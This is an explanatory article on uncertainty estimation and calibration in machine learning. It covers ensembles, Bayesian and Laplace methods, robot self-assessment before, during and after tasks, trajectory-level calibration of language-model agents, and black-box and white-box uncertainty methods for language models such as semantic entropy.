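The ensemble was the best calibrated in both conditions and the best at detecting the house numbers. Monte Carlo dropout improved calibration by less and did not improve detection. Even the ensemble was badly overconfident on the corrupted images.

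BatchEnsemble, which saves computing resources by having its members share most of their weights, had an ECE of 0.032 on ordinary images and 0.308 on corrupted ones, little better than a single network. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, Zamyatin and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble's members made almost identical predictions. The researchers caution that the design's inventors got better results with larger networks and longer training.

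The ranking also depends on the task. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) used tables of numerical data instead of images, and on one of its two datasets all three methods tied on calibration under shift. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) measured how well each method's variance tracked the size of its errors. For a five-member ensemble, the rank correlation was 0.83 under strong shift but only about 0.04 under moderate and mild shift, probably because the members had converged on nearly the same solution. Monte Carlo dropout kept a moderate correlation under the weaker shifts.

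Ensembles often still need calibration, and engineers can scale either the members before averaging them or the average itself. Roschewitz and colleagues tested three-member ensembles and found that scaling first gave better calibration on data unlike the training data, while scaling afterwards was often better on familiar data. A likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence where the members disagree. The average of calibrated members therefore tends to be too cautious on familiar data, but that caution is useful when accuracy drops.

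### Intrinsic to the model

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Engineers start with a prior, *p*(*θ*), which describes the weights they consider plausible before seeing any data. Training updates it with the data *D* by Bayes' rule:

*p*(*θ* | *D*) ∝ *p*(*D* | *θ*) × *p*(*θ*)

The posterior is the probability of each possible set of weights given the training data. To make a prediction, the program averages the predictions from every possible set of weights, counting each in proportion to its posterior probability. No one can calculate this average exactly for a large network. A common approximation gives every weight a mean and a standard deviation, so a network with 10 million weights has to learn 20 million numbers. The program then draws several sets of weights for each input and averages their predictions.

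This approach requires control of the architecture and the training run, and it can reduce accuracy. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) found that a network trained this way was less accurate on CIFAR-10 than an ordinary one. It was also worse at detecting unfamiliar images (AUROC 0.887, compared with 0.921 for the ordinary network and 0.940 for an ensemble), but it was better calibrated than the ordinary network on corrupted images. Roschewitz and colleagues did not test Bayesian training, but they cite a 2023 comparison by Seligmann and colleagues in which ensembles withstood shifts better than any single Bayesian method. In theory the posterior gives calibrated predictions if the prior is correct, but Heiss and colleagues point out that engineers rarely know the correct prior.

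A simpler intrinsic method is to give the network a second output for the variance, as in the earlier forecasts of delivery times. Engineers train both outputs with the negative log-likelihood. If forecasts for one district typically miss by 10 minutes, the loss is lowest when the predicted standard deviation there is about 10 minutes. The second output adds almost no computation and needs only one pass, but engineers have to add it before training.

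The reported variance describes the scatter in the training data. Training does not force the variance to be large for a district the network has never seen. Engineers therefore often combine several such networks in an ensemble, because disagreement among them can reveal that they lack knowledge of a district.

Changing only the last part of a model is sometimes enough to reduce overconfidence. *Beyond Accuracy* replaced the final classifier of its satellite-image models with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training examples. Under heavy cloud, this roughly halved overconfidence while accuracy stayed similar, whereas temperature scaling had made no difference.

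### Does a trained model rule out the other methods?

Monte Carlo dropout needs a network that was trained with dropout, meaning it learned to work with parts switched off. An engineer can download such a network years later and, with enough access to switch parts off again, sample predictions without retraining it. Canal and colleagues classify the method as integral to training, but they also note that it needs no separate retraining.

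Laplace approximations share features of both the first and third groups. They give an already trained network a distribution over its weights, as in a Bayesian network.

1. The engineer takes the trained weights, which lie at or near a minimum of the training loss.
2. She measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the weights move away from that minimum.
3. She fits a normal distribution centered on the trained weights. Its covariance matrix is the inverse of the matrix of curvatures.
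4. The program averages predictions over this distribution, by sampling weights or with an approximate formula.

For a single weight, the standard deviation is 1/√*h*, where *h* is the curvature. If *h* = 100, small changes to the weight make the model fit the data much worse, and the standard deviation is 0.1. If *h* = 4, the data constrain the weight less, and the standard deviation is 0.5.

For a network with 10 million weights, the full matrix of curvatures would have 100 trillion entries. Daxberger and colleagues therefore recommend computing the matrix only for the last layer and simplifying it. In their tests, this added very little computing time and preserved the network's accuracy. On five datasets with realistic shifts, the method was much better calibrated than the original networks and competitive with temperature scaling and ensembles.

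More recent results are mixed. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that assuming a normal distribution limits the method's quality. In *Evidential Transformation Network*, Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) applied a Laplace approximation to a network trained on ImageNet. With mutual information as the score, it detected unfamiliar images better than their other methods on all three tests, but accuracy fell to 70%, compared with 80% for a method that preserves the network's labels. They also report an average precision near zero for ranking correct answers above wrong ones, which is probably a mistake, because with 70% of answers correct even the worst possible ranking would score about 0.48.

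Chun and colleagues' own method is another exception. An evidential network is normally an intrinsic design. It outputs one positive number per label, and the total represents the amount of evidence. Outputs of (6, 3, 1) and (60, 30, 10) both give probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the second represents ten times as much evidence. Their method turns an ordinary trained network into an evidential one by keeping its weights fixed and training a small additional module, which rescales the logits by a different factor for each input.

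Ensembles don't always require a new training run either. For their tests on realistic distribution shifts, Daxberger and colleagues built theirs from models that other researchers had already trained. JUCAL also works with already trained ensembles, using only the members' output probabilities and a calibration set.

Canal and colleagues could answer that Laplace approximations and the evidential module count as "added after training" by their definition, since neither changes the original weights. The rule would then hold for those two methods, but engineers would have to look for a weight distribution in two groups. That answer doesn't work for Monte Carlo dropout or ready-made ensembles, which Canal and colleagues explicitly assign to training.

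Researchers also disagree about the labels. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights a network passes through late in training. Canal and colleagues' guide lists it among the training-based and intrinsic methods, while Daxberger and colleagues call it post-hoc. An engineer who has only the final weights would have to train the network further to use it. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) classifies Laplace approximations as post-hoc and Monte Carlo dropout as not post-hoc. The paper's own method, GAPA, adds uncertainty to a frozen network by comparing its internal values for a new input with stored values from the training inputs. It leaves the original predictions unchanged but requires at least some of the training data.

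Asking what access an engineer still has is more useful than asking whether training has ended. Suppose two hospitals use the same trained eye-scan program. One sends its scans to a web service that returns only probabilities, while the other has the weights and the original training scans. Choosing methods by whether training has ended gives both hospitals the same list, although the second has many more options.

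| What the engineer has | Methods she can use |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities and labelled examples | Temperature scaling, histogram binning, conformal prediction |
| Outputs of several models trained for the same task | An ensemble, plus JUCAL if she has labelled examples |
| A network trained with dropout, and control over how it runs | Monte Carlo dropout |
| The weights and training data | Laplace approximations, GAPA |
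| Weights saved from late in training | SWAG |
| The data and computing power to train again | New ensemble members, training penalties, Bayesian networks, variance outputs |

An engineer with full access can combine methods from more than one group. Roschewitz and colleagues got their best overall calibration by combining two. They started from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for later adaptation, and trained them further on each task. They then scaled the temperature of each resulting model and averaged the predictions.

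## Is the estimate made before, during or after the task?

A robot can use the same confidence score to decide whether to accept a job, stop halfway, or ask someone to inspect the result. It has different information and options at each of these points. Robotics papers use the terms *a priori*, *in situ* and *post hoc* for assessments made before, during and after the task.

*Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) describes the information a robot needs before, during and after a task, and how it can use the estimate at each stage.

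| When | What the robot knows | What the estimate is for |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Its planned actions, the conditions each one requires, and how often each has succeeded | Accepting or delegating the task, choosing between plans |
| During | The same, plus its progress so far and any departures from the plan | Changing the plan, asking for help, stopping |
| After | A record of what it did and what happened | Checking the result, improving later estimates |

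The proof of concept uses a small humanoid robot called Nao. Its "dance" action has a stored success probability of 0.9, requires the arms to be down at the start, and fails if the robot stops standing. Before dancing, Nao can report 0.9 as its estimate. While dancing, it monitors whether it is still standing, and afterwards it updates the probability. If the 0.9 came from nine successes in ten attempts and the next dance failed, a simple count would lower it to 9/11, or about 0.82.

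An estimate made after the task can still be uncertain, even though it is no longer a forecast. A robot that has filled a bin with screws may not know whether they are all the right type, and a low score would give its human partner a reason to check. The estimate comes too late to prevent the mistake, but it may prevent someone from building a gearbox with the wrong parts. An estimate made during the task leaves time to change course, and Norton and colleagues note that the robot may even switch to a different goal.

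### Reassessing after a surprise

A forecast made before the task can quickly go out of date, for example if debris falls across a robot's planned route. The robot could repeat its full assessment at regular intervals, but this wastes computing time when nothing has changed. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, propose an event-triggered method that reassesses only when the robot's observations stop matching its predictions.

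1. Before the task, the robot simulates it many times. It stores the range of observations it expects at each moment and reports how confident it is of a good enough result.
2. During the task, it compares each new observation with the stored prediction.
3. If the observation is too unlikely, the robot runs new simulations from its current position, replaces the stored predictions and reports a new confidence.
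4. Otherwise it continues without reassessing.

The comparison uses the surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.60 to seeing no craters, 0.25 to seeing one, 0.12 to seeing two and 0.03 to seeing three. If it sees one crater, the index is 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. If it sees two, the index is 0.03. With a threshold of 0.05, seeing two craters triggers a reassessment but seeing one does not.

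Conlon and colleagues tested the method with a simulated robot that had to deliver cargo to any one of three destinations. Craters could break the robot, and dust disturbed its movement. One version of the robot picked a destination at random. Another assessed all three at the start and went to the one with the highest confidence. A third did the same but could reassess on the way and change its destination. Each version attempted 100 deliveries in each environment.

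When the obstacles stayed where the robot expected them, both kinds of assessment led to significantly more deliveries than a random choice, with no difference between them. When the obstacles moved without warning after ten time steps, the robot that could reassess made significantly more deliveries than either of the others. In a separate experiment with a single destination, its confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared.

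This was a favorable test, because the robot's model of its own movement was perfect and only its map was out of date. The robot could also detect which obstacles had changed and add them to its model. If it detected a problem but couldn't identify the cause, its new simulations would start from the right place but might repeat the same error about the route ahead.

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* tests a later version on a wheeled robot that has to reach its goal within 60 seconds of driving. In simulation, each comparison took about 0.003 seconds, while a full reassessment took 46 seconds because it required ten runs of a detailed simulator. A higher threshold triggered more reassessments, which kept the robot's confidence closer to what constant reassessment would have given but used more computing time. Even with a perfect model, some reassessments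 are unnecessary. For a continuous measurement such as position, a threshold of 0.05 triggers one by chance at about 5% of the checks.

In trials with a real robot, predictions matched observations significantly less well when the robot's model left out sandbags or a box on its path. The paper proposes this match as a measure of model validity, one of the FaMSeC factors that previously had no detailed method for computing them. But the measure needs observations from the task, so a supervisor can't use it to detect a bad model before the robot sets off.

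### Checking the first assessment with a second

Information gathered during a task can also show whether an earlier forecast deserves trust. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, start from a method that tracks the assumptions behind a robot's design, such as the assumption that its camera works. It estimates the final cost of a task as

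cost so far + expected remaining cost × *η*

The factor *η* comes from earlier cases with similar violations of the assumptions. Suppose a robot with a faulty camera has used 20 seconds of a 60-second limit, and its planner estimates that it needs 30 more. If similar faults made past tasks take 1.5 times as long, the estimate becomes 20 + 45 = 65 seconds, and the robot predicts failure. In practice, the method uses several past cases, and its estimated probability of success is the share of them in which the robot would finish on time.

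A second model then estimates the probability that this prediction of success or failure is correct. It uses four pieces of information:

- how far the current situation is from the nearest cases in the first model's training data
- the probability that the first model gave to its prediction
- the cost so far as a share of the predicted final cost
- the percentage of the task already completed

Cao and colleagues tested the two models on a simulated robot driving to its charger and on a real Sawyer robot arm arranging blocks on a table.

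| Model | ECE, driving | AUROC, driving | ECE, robot arm | AUROC, robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.092 | 0.916 | 0.244 | 0.774 |
| First model with extra training data | 0.039 | 0.985 | 0.171 | 0.886 |
| Second model | 0.007 | 0.939 | 0.026 | 0.948 |

Two standard corrections reduced the ECE about as much as the second model did: Platt calibration, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probabilities, and isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases. Neither changed the AUROC much, because both essentially preserve the order of the probabilities.

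The AUROCs in the table are not fully comparable. The first model's AUROC measures how well it ranks successful attempts above failed ones, while the second's measures how well it ranks the first model's correct predictions above its wrong ones. The increase from 0.774 to 0.948 therefore shows that the second model is good at detecting the first one's mistakes, but it doesn't directly show that the robot got better at forecasting success. The second model's scores could be used to improve the forecast. For example, if the first model predicts success and the second gives this prediction a 20% chance of being correct, the robot has an 80% chance of failing. Cao and colleagues leave the best way of combining the models to future work.

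For the robot arm, removing the first model's own probability from the inputs lowered the second model's AUROC only from 0.948 to 0.941, so progress and similarity to past cases provided nearly all the useful information. Progress is easy to measure when the robot can count the blocks it still has to swap, but Cao and colleagues warn that it can be hard to define for complex tasks.

### Why calibrated steps are not enough

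Language-model agents often work on tasks with no simple measure of progress. One way to forecast their success is to ask for their confidence at each step and multiply the answers, but this can fail even if the confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated. Frasca and colleagues suggest the same calculation for robots whose tasks are plain sequences of actions.

Suppose an agent takes two steps, states a confidence of 0.8 for each, and gets each one right in 80% of its runs. The chance that both succeed depends on whether the errors happen in the same runs.

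| Errors in the two steps | Chance that both steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| Always in the same runs | 0.80 |
| Never in the same run | 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.60 |

Lin and colleagues give the general formula for two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

P(both succeed) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two outcomes. In the example the square root is 0.16, so a correlation of 1 raises the result from 0.64 to 0.80 and a correlation of −0.25 lowers it to 0.60. The two confidence scores do not determine the correlation.

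Multiplying the probabilities is exact if each one after the first is the chance that the step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. When the errors always coincide, every run that passes the first step also passes the second, so the product is 0.8 × 1 = 0.80. When they never coincide, only 60 of the 80 runs that pass the first step also pass the second, so the product is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. This calculation still applies only if the agent can't recover from a failed step.

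Lin and colleagues measured the effect on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent must complete chores within 50 steps. They counted a step as correct if a planning program found that it didn't increase the distance to the goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no wrong step among them. The true figure was 62%, because wrong steps tended to occur in the same runs.

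Multiplication also compounds any overconfidence in the individual steps, which pushes the error in the opposite direction. If an agent states 95% confidence in each of four independent steps but is right only 80% of the time on each, the product is 81%, while the true chance of success is 41%. Lin and colleagues multiplied confidences across chains of four questions and found that ECE rose from 0.16–0.20 for individual steps to 0.36–0.53 for the whole chain.

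### Calibration along a trajectory

An alternative is to ask the agent at every step how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues consider these forecasts calibrated only if they match the success rate at each step separately. For example, of the runs with a 70% forecast at step 10, 70% should eventually succeed.

Their metric, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), is easier to compute but less strict. It pairs every forecast with the final outcome of its run, then calculates ordinary ECE over all the pairs. This pooling can hide errors. Suppose an agent always forecasts a 60% chance of success, once at the start of each run and again at a late checkpoint if the run gets that far. It starts 200 runs and 140 succeed, including 40 of the 100 that reach the late checkpoint. The forecast is 10 percentage points too low at the start and 20 points too high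 at the late checkpoint. But 180 of the 300 pairs are successes, exactly 60%, so the TC-ECE is zero.

Lin and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap, which is the average forecast minus the success rate at each stage, so a positive gap in the table means overconfidence. They tested four models, two on ALFWorld and two on HotpotQA, where an agent searches for articles to answer a question in at most six steps.

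| Task | Model | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap | TC-ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 | 0.125 |
| HotpotQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 | 0.248 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 | 0.209 |
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 | 0.650 |

All four models were overconfident late in their runs, although Gemini's late gap is based on only 13 forecasts. Correcting the Qwen2.5-32B forecasts with isotonic regression reduced the TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged. An engineer who looked only at the pooled figure would wrongly think the problem was solved. Correcting early and late steps separately would make more sense.

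One reason for the late gap is that successful runs on ALFWorld tend to finish early, so the runs that continue are mostly failing. In Qwen3.5-9B's runs, the easiest type of chore took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. A forecaster using only the step number could exploit this pattern, and Lin and colleagues used one as a baseline.

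On ALFWorld, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 for Llama. The models' own forecasts scored 0.533 and 0.293, so Llama's were worse than chance. Most HotpotQA runs were short, which made the step number less informative. Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts scored 0.591 on HotpotQA and the baseline scored 0.562, a difference too small to show which was better. Gemini's forecasts ranked outcomes clearly better than the baseline did. The baseline was better calibrated in all four cases.

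However, the baseline can't replace the agent's forecasts for every purpose. It gives the same probability to all runs at the same step, so a supervisor watching ten agents at step 20 can't use it to decide which one to stop. Its high AUROC comes entirely from comparing forecasts made at different steps.

The ALFWorld runs also show why an early warning matters. In runs with a wrong step, the first mistake came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth for Llama, and both models were about 85% confident in that action. In around 60% of these runs, the agent got as close to the goal as it had been before the mistake, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the mistake. Both models are small, so leading agents may recover more often.

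### Scoring whole trajectories

Agents can also produce signals of uncertainty without being asked for a forecast, such as the probabilities they assign to the words they write. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, averaged such signals over complete runs of *τ*²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. With GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, word probabilities and stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69. They argue that simple averages are a poor fit for agents, because an agent can reduce its uncertainty as it works. A booking agent that doesn't know the travel date should be uncertain at first, ask the customer, and then proceed with confidence, but an average over all its steps counts the initial uncertainty against it.

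Two studies from August 2026 compare more elaborate methods. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) adapts methods designed for single answers and applies them to five models on *τ*²-bench and another set of tasks with software tools. Some methods run the same task three more times and measure how well the new runs agree with the original. One of these compares the kinds of action used. If the original run searched, booked and sent a message, and a new run only searched and sent a message, they share two of three kinds of action, so the agreement is 2/3.

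| Source of the score | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | None | 0.628 |
| The model's judgment of its own run | One more call to the model | 0.691 |
| Same actions in repeated runs | Three more runs | 0.705 |
| Same final message in repeated runs | Three more runs and text comparisons | 0.603 |
| Same outcome in repeated runs, according to another model | Three more runs and three calls | 0.686 |

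These averages are optimistic because they use the best variant of each method for every combination of model and dataset, while an engineer has to choose a variant before she knows the results. The choice matters most for word probabilities. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, averaging one such score over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.725, but using only its value at the first step gave 0.228.

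Agreement between runs is also misleading when an agent keeps failing. GPT-4o-mini completed only 11% of the telecom tasks, and comparing outcomes on those tasks gave an AUROC of 0.342, probably because most of the matching runs had failed in the same way. It may also be impossible to repeat a run that sends emails or deletes files.

Bouchard and Chauhan computed all their scores after the run, so their results apply to checking finished work. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, also tested scores during the run. Their method, RUPA, represents a run as a graph whose nodes are events such as messages, tool calls and error reports. Links connect each step to earlier events that it depends on or repeats. The uncertainty of a step is its own uncertainty plus a contribution from its history, in which linked events count more:

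step uncertainty = own uncertainty + 0.7 × average over linked events + 0.3 × average over all earlier steps

Both averages give recent events more weight. Suppose an agent has an uncertainty of only 0.1 about its current step, but the step relies on a search that returned an error. If the average is 0.8 over the linked events and 0.4 over all earlier steps, the result is 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.78.

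On three sets of tasks, RUPA had a higher average AUROC than five other methods for each of six open models, beating the best alternative by 0.01 to 0.05. But for GPT-OSS-120B on *τ*²-bench, it scored 0.577, while UProp, an earlier method that also passes uncertainty from step to step, scored 0.716. RUPA also detected failures better when Ma and colleagues showed it only the beginning of each run, which they tested with one model on two of the three sets.

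Ma and colleagues then used the scores to guide agents, which proposed several actions at each step and took the one with the lowest uncertainty. On a set of command-line tasks, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 21% of the time with RUPA, 14% with a simpler score based on word probabilities, and 11% when it chose at random. These success rates are better evidence than an AUROC that an estimate is useful during a task, because they show what happens when an agent acts on it. But the comparison of AUROCs has no baseline that uses only the step number. RUPA heavily weights repeated actions, which may be more common in long runs, so some of its advantage could come from detecting long runs.

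### Asking the same agent at all three moments

An agent has more information after a task than before it, so its estimate should improve. Two 2026 studies tested this by asking agents about the same tasks before, during and after their work, and found different results.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on tasks in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated environment. Before starting, the models generally predicted that they would complete nearly everything. During the task, they overestimated their progress, and the error grew to between 11 and 22 percentage points in the later stages, possibly because progress gets harder to check. At the beginning, an agent that reports no completed items is usually right. Later, it has to verify that its new actions worked and that the items it completed earlier are still complete.

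All eight models estimated their results more accurately after the task than before it, though they still generally overestimated them. They also judged more accurately whether they had succeeded, but their confidence rose too, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of these final judgments was still between 0.09 and 0.35.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) also found overconfidence before, during and after the task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success and succeeded 22% of the time. But estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, although the difference was not always significant.

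The findings may be compatible, because *EmbodiedMonitor* measured accuracy and calibration, while Kaddour and colleagues' comparison concerns discrimination. An agent whose forecasts were too high for every task may correct them after finishing and still be worse at telling which tasks failed. The two studies also used different tasks, and success may be easier to see in some than in others.

The wording of the question also matters. Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration when they asked agents to look for bugs in the work instead of asking whether it had succeeded.

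## How do the methods for language models differ?

An eye-scan program assigns a probability to each diagnosis on a fixed list. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or parts of words, and builds its answer one token at a time. When asked for the capital of France, it may divide the probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Each wording may have a low probability even if the model almost always answers that the capital is Paris.

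The older schemes fit free text poorly because confidence scores, output distributions and prediction sets all assume a list of distinct answers. Someone first has to decide which texts count as the same answer.

Users also tend to have less access to language models. Many commercial models run on the provider's computers, and users see only the text. Methods that need only this text are called black-box, and methods that use the model's probabilities, internal values or weights are called white-box. Some access falls between the two, because many services also return token probabilities, as Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*.

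### Estimates from the text alone

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) sorts black-box methods for single answers into five families.

**Stated confidence.** The simplest method is to ask the model for a confidence number along with its answer. This number may reflect a style of speaking learned in training more than the model's real chance of being right, so some prompts ask for several candidate answers at once. One of these methods, the verbalized probability distribution (VPD), includes "none of the above" and requires the probabilities to add up to 1, for example Paris 0.62, London 0.18, Berlin 0.05 and none of the above 0.15. Other methods convert phrases into numbers, so "I am not very sure" might count as 0.3.

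**Agreement among sampled answers.** Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. These methods sample several answers and measure how much they differ. SelfCheckGPT, for example, checks how strongly the other samples contradict each sentence of an answer. SPUQ also rewords the question.

Explanation-based methods examine the reasoning behind an answer. COTA compares the steps in several chains of reasoning. T3, designed for multiple-choice questions, has the model argue for every option before it assigns probabilities.

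**Multiple agents.** In Collab Calibration, some agents propose answers and others discuss them. The final confidence is the average confidence in the answer with the most support.

DiNCo is a **hybrid** method that combines a model's stated confidence with agreement among its sampled answers. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.9 in its answer, but when asked about two incompatible alternatives, it states 0.7 and 0.4. The three numbers add up to 2, so DiNCo divides 0.9 by 2 to get 0.45. If 70% of sampled answers agree with the model's answer, the final score is the average of 0.45 and 0.70, or about 0.58.

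SteerConf, another hybrid, repeats a question using prompts that encourage different levels of caution. It multiplies the average stated confidence by one factor for how stable the confidence is and another for how often the answers match. If three prompts produce the same answer with confidences of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the average is 0.8, but the variation in confidence lowers the score to 0.66.

Most of these methods draw several samples, but Wang and Zhang put a method in the second family only if it relies mainly on variation among the answers.

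### Entropy over meanings

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, groups answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are, so differences in wording alone don't count as uncertainty.

1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. A second, smaller model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other.
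3. The share of answers in each group serves as the probability of that meaning.
4. The score is the entropy of these probabilities.

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked for the capital of Australia. Seven answers say Sydney and three say Canberra, all in different words. The entropy over meanings is

−(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3) ≈ 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits

Without the grouping, ten different texts would give log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, the same as if the model had named ten different cities.

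The majority answer here is wrong, because Australia's capital is Canberra. If all ten answers had been Sydney, the entropy would have been zero, but the answer would still have been wrong. Agreement shows that a model's answer is stable, but a model that has learned a common misconception can repeat it every time.

The entropy also measures uncertainty about the question as a whole, so it is 0.88 bits whether the system finally reports Sydney or Canberra. The share of samples that agree with the reported answer is 0.7 for Sydney but 0.3 for Canberra.

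Strict grouping can separate answers that differ only in detail. For example, "Sydney, in New South Wales" implies "Sydney", but not the reverse. Lin, Trivedi and Sun proposed measures based instead on how similar each pair of answers is. Deg is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs, including each answer paired with itself. EigV treats the answers as a network and uses its eigenvalues to estimate the number of distinct meanings. The table shows the three measures when pairs of answers with the same meaning have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have 0.

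| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Deg | EigV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with one meaning | 0 bits | 0 | 1 |
| Seven and three | 0.88 bits | 0.42 | 2 |
| Five and five | 1 bit | 0.50 | 2 |
| Ten different meanings | 3.32 bits | 0.90 | 10 |

In these clear-cut cases EigV ignores how evenly the answers divide, while the other two respond to it.

### Estimates from probabilities and internal states

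With token probabilities, an engineer can score an answer without sampling again. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each calculated given the earlier tokens. The usual uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of this product:

*U* = −Σ_t log *P*(*y*_t | earlier tokens, *x*)

When an answer's score is the product of its token probabilities, longer answers score lower even if every token has the same probability. At a probability of 0.9 per token, a five-token answer scores 0.59 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.12. Averaging over the tokens removes this effect but still gives unimportant words as much weight as the name or number that determines whether the answer is right.

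P(True) measures confidence as the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. Token probabilities can also replace the counts in semantic entropy. If the wordings for Sydney account for 90% of the probability of the sampled answers and those for Canberra 10%, the entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.47 bits.

CoCoA, a hybrid that Hobelsberger and colleagues tested, multiplies the negative log-probability of an answer by its average dissimilarity from other samples. In the example, an answer of Sydney has an average dissimilarity of 0.3. If every sample were Sydney, the product would be zero, even if the answer had a low probability. For high-risk uses, they suggest taking the larger of the two uncertainties instead of their product, which would accept fewer answers.

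Probes need more detailed access to the model than the other methods do. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal values a language model computes while it processes a question or answer. Engineers train it on past examples to predict, for instance, whether the answer is correct. A semantic entropy probe learns to predict semantic entropy, so the system doesn't have to generate ten answers each time.

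### Two schemes for the same methods

Wang and Zhang's families describe the evidence a method uses. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, start from where uncertainty enters the process of writing an answer:

*y* = decoding(*P*(*x*, *θ*))

Here *x* is the user's input, *θ* stands for the model's weights, and *P* gives the probabilities of the next token at each step. Decoding is the procedure that picks tokens from those probabilities. Each part is a possible source of uncertainty:

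- **Input:** the question may be ambiguous, or a small change in wording may change the answer.
- **Parameters:** other plausible weights might give a different answer.
- **Token distribution:** the model may spread its probability over several tokens.
- **Decoding:** random choices may lead to different texts.

Ou and colleagues also divide methods into four types: Bayesian methods, ensembles, consensus-based methods (which compare several outputs from one model), and single-pass methods (which need only one output). The table shows how the two schemes classify some of the same methods.

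| Method | Wang and Zhang | Type in Ou and colleagues | Source in Ou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Stated confidence | Single-pass | None given |
| SelfCheckGPT | Agreement | Consensus-based | Decoding |
| SPUQ | Agreement, with reworded questions | Consensus-based | Input and decoding |
| Semantic entropy | Agreement | Consensus-based, white-box | Decoding and token distribution |
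| Topo-UQ, which compares reasoning | Explanations | Consensus-based | Reasoning |
| BSDetector, which adds a self-check to agreement | Hybrid | Consensus-based | Decoding |
| Probability of the whole answer | Outside the scheme | Single-pass, white-box | Token distribution |

The disagreement about semantic entropy arises because the method has two versions, one that uses counts and one that uses probabilities. Ou and colleagues treat "reasoning" as a combined effect of the four basic sources, so it is not listed as one of them.

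The broader scheme can include white-box methods, but its sources are hard to separate in practice. The ten answers, seven of Sydney and three of Canberra, differ both because decoding was random and because the token distribution gave both cities some probability. If decoding always picked the most probable token, all ten answers would normally be identical, which would hide the uncertainty in the token distribution. An engineer therefore can't tell from a source label what caused a particular disagreement. The older labels don't help either, since Wang and Zhang associate repeated sampling mainly with aleatoric uncertainty, and Hobelsberger and colleagues with epistemic uncertainty.

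### Three comparisons

The three studies tested different models on different tasks, with only trivia questions in common.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobelsberger and colleagues, October 2025 | Llama-3.2-3B | Yes/no questions, reading comprehension, trivia, school mathematics | 4 |
| Wang and Zhang, 2026 | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini | Trivia, questions that combine facts, questions in a conversation, multiple choice | 24 |
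| Ou and colleagues, June 2026 | Qwen3-1.7B and 4B, Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, DeepSeek-V3 | Trivia, school mathematics, programming | 21 |

Wang and Zhang had the models reason before answering and used 500 questions from each dataset. Methods that compare samples used five samples per question. For the three tasks with free-text answers, another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether each answer matched the reference. The table shows averages over the four models.

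| Method | AUROC, free text | ECE, free text | AUROC, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, asked once | 0.722 | 0.235 | 0.758 |
| VPD, asked once | 0.771 | 0.141 | 0.795 |
| Stated confidence, five samples | 0.808 | 0.121 | 0.809 |
| VPD, five samples | 0.825 | **0.086** | **0.844** |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.156 | 0.692 |
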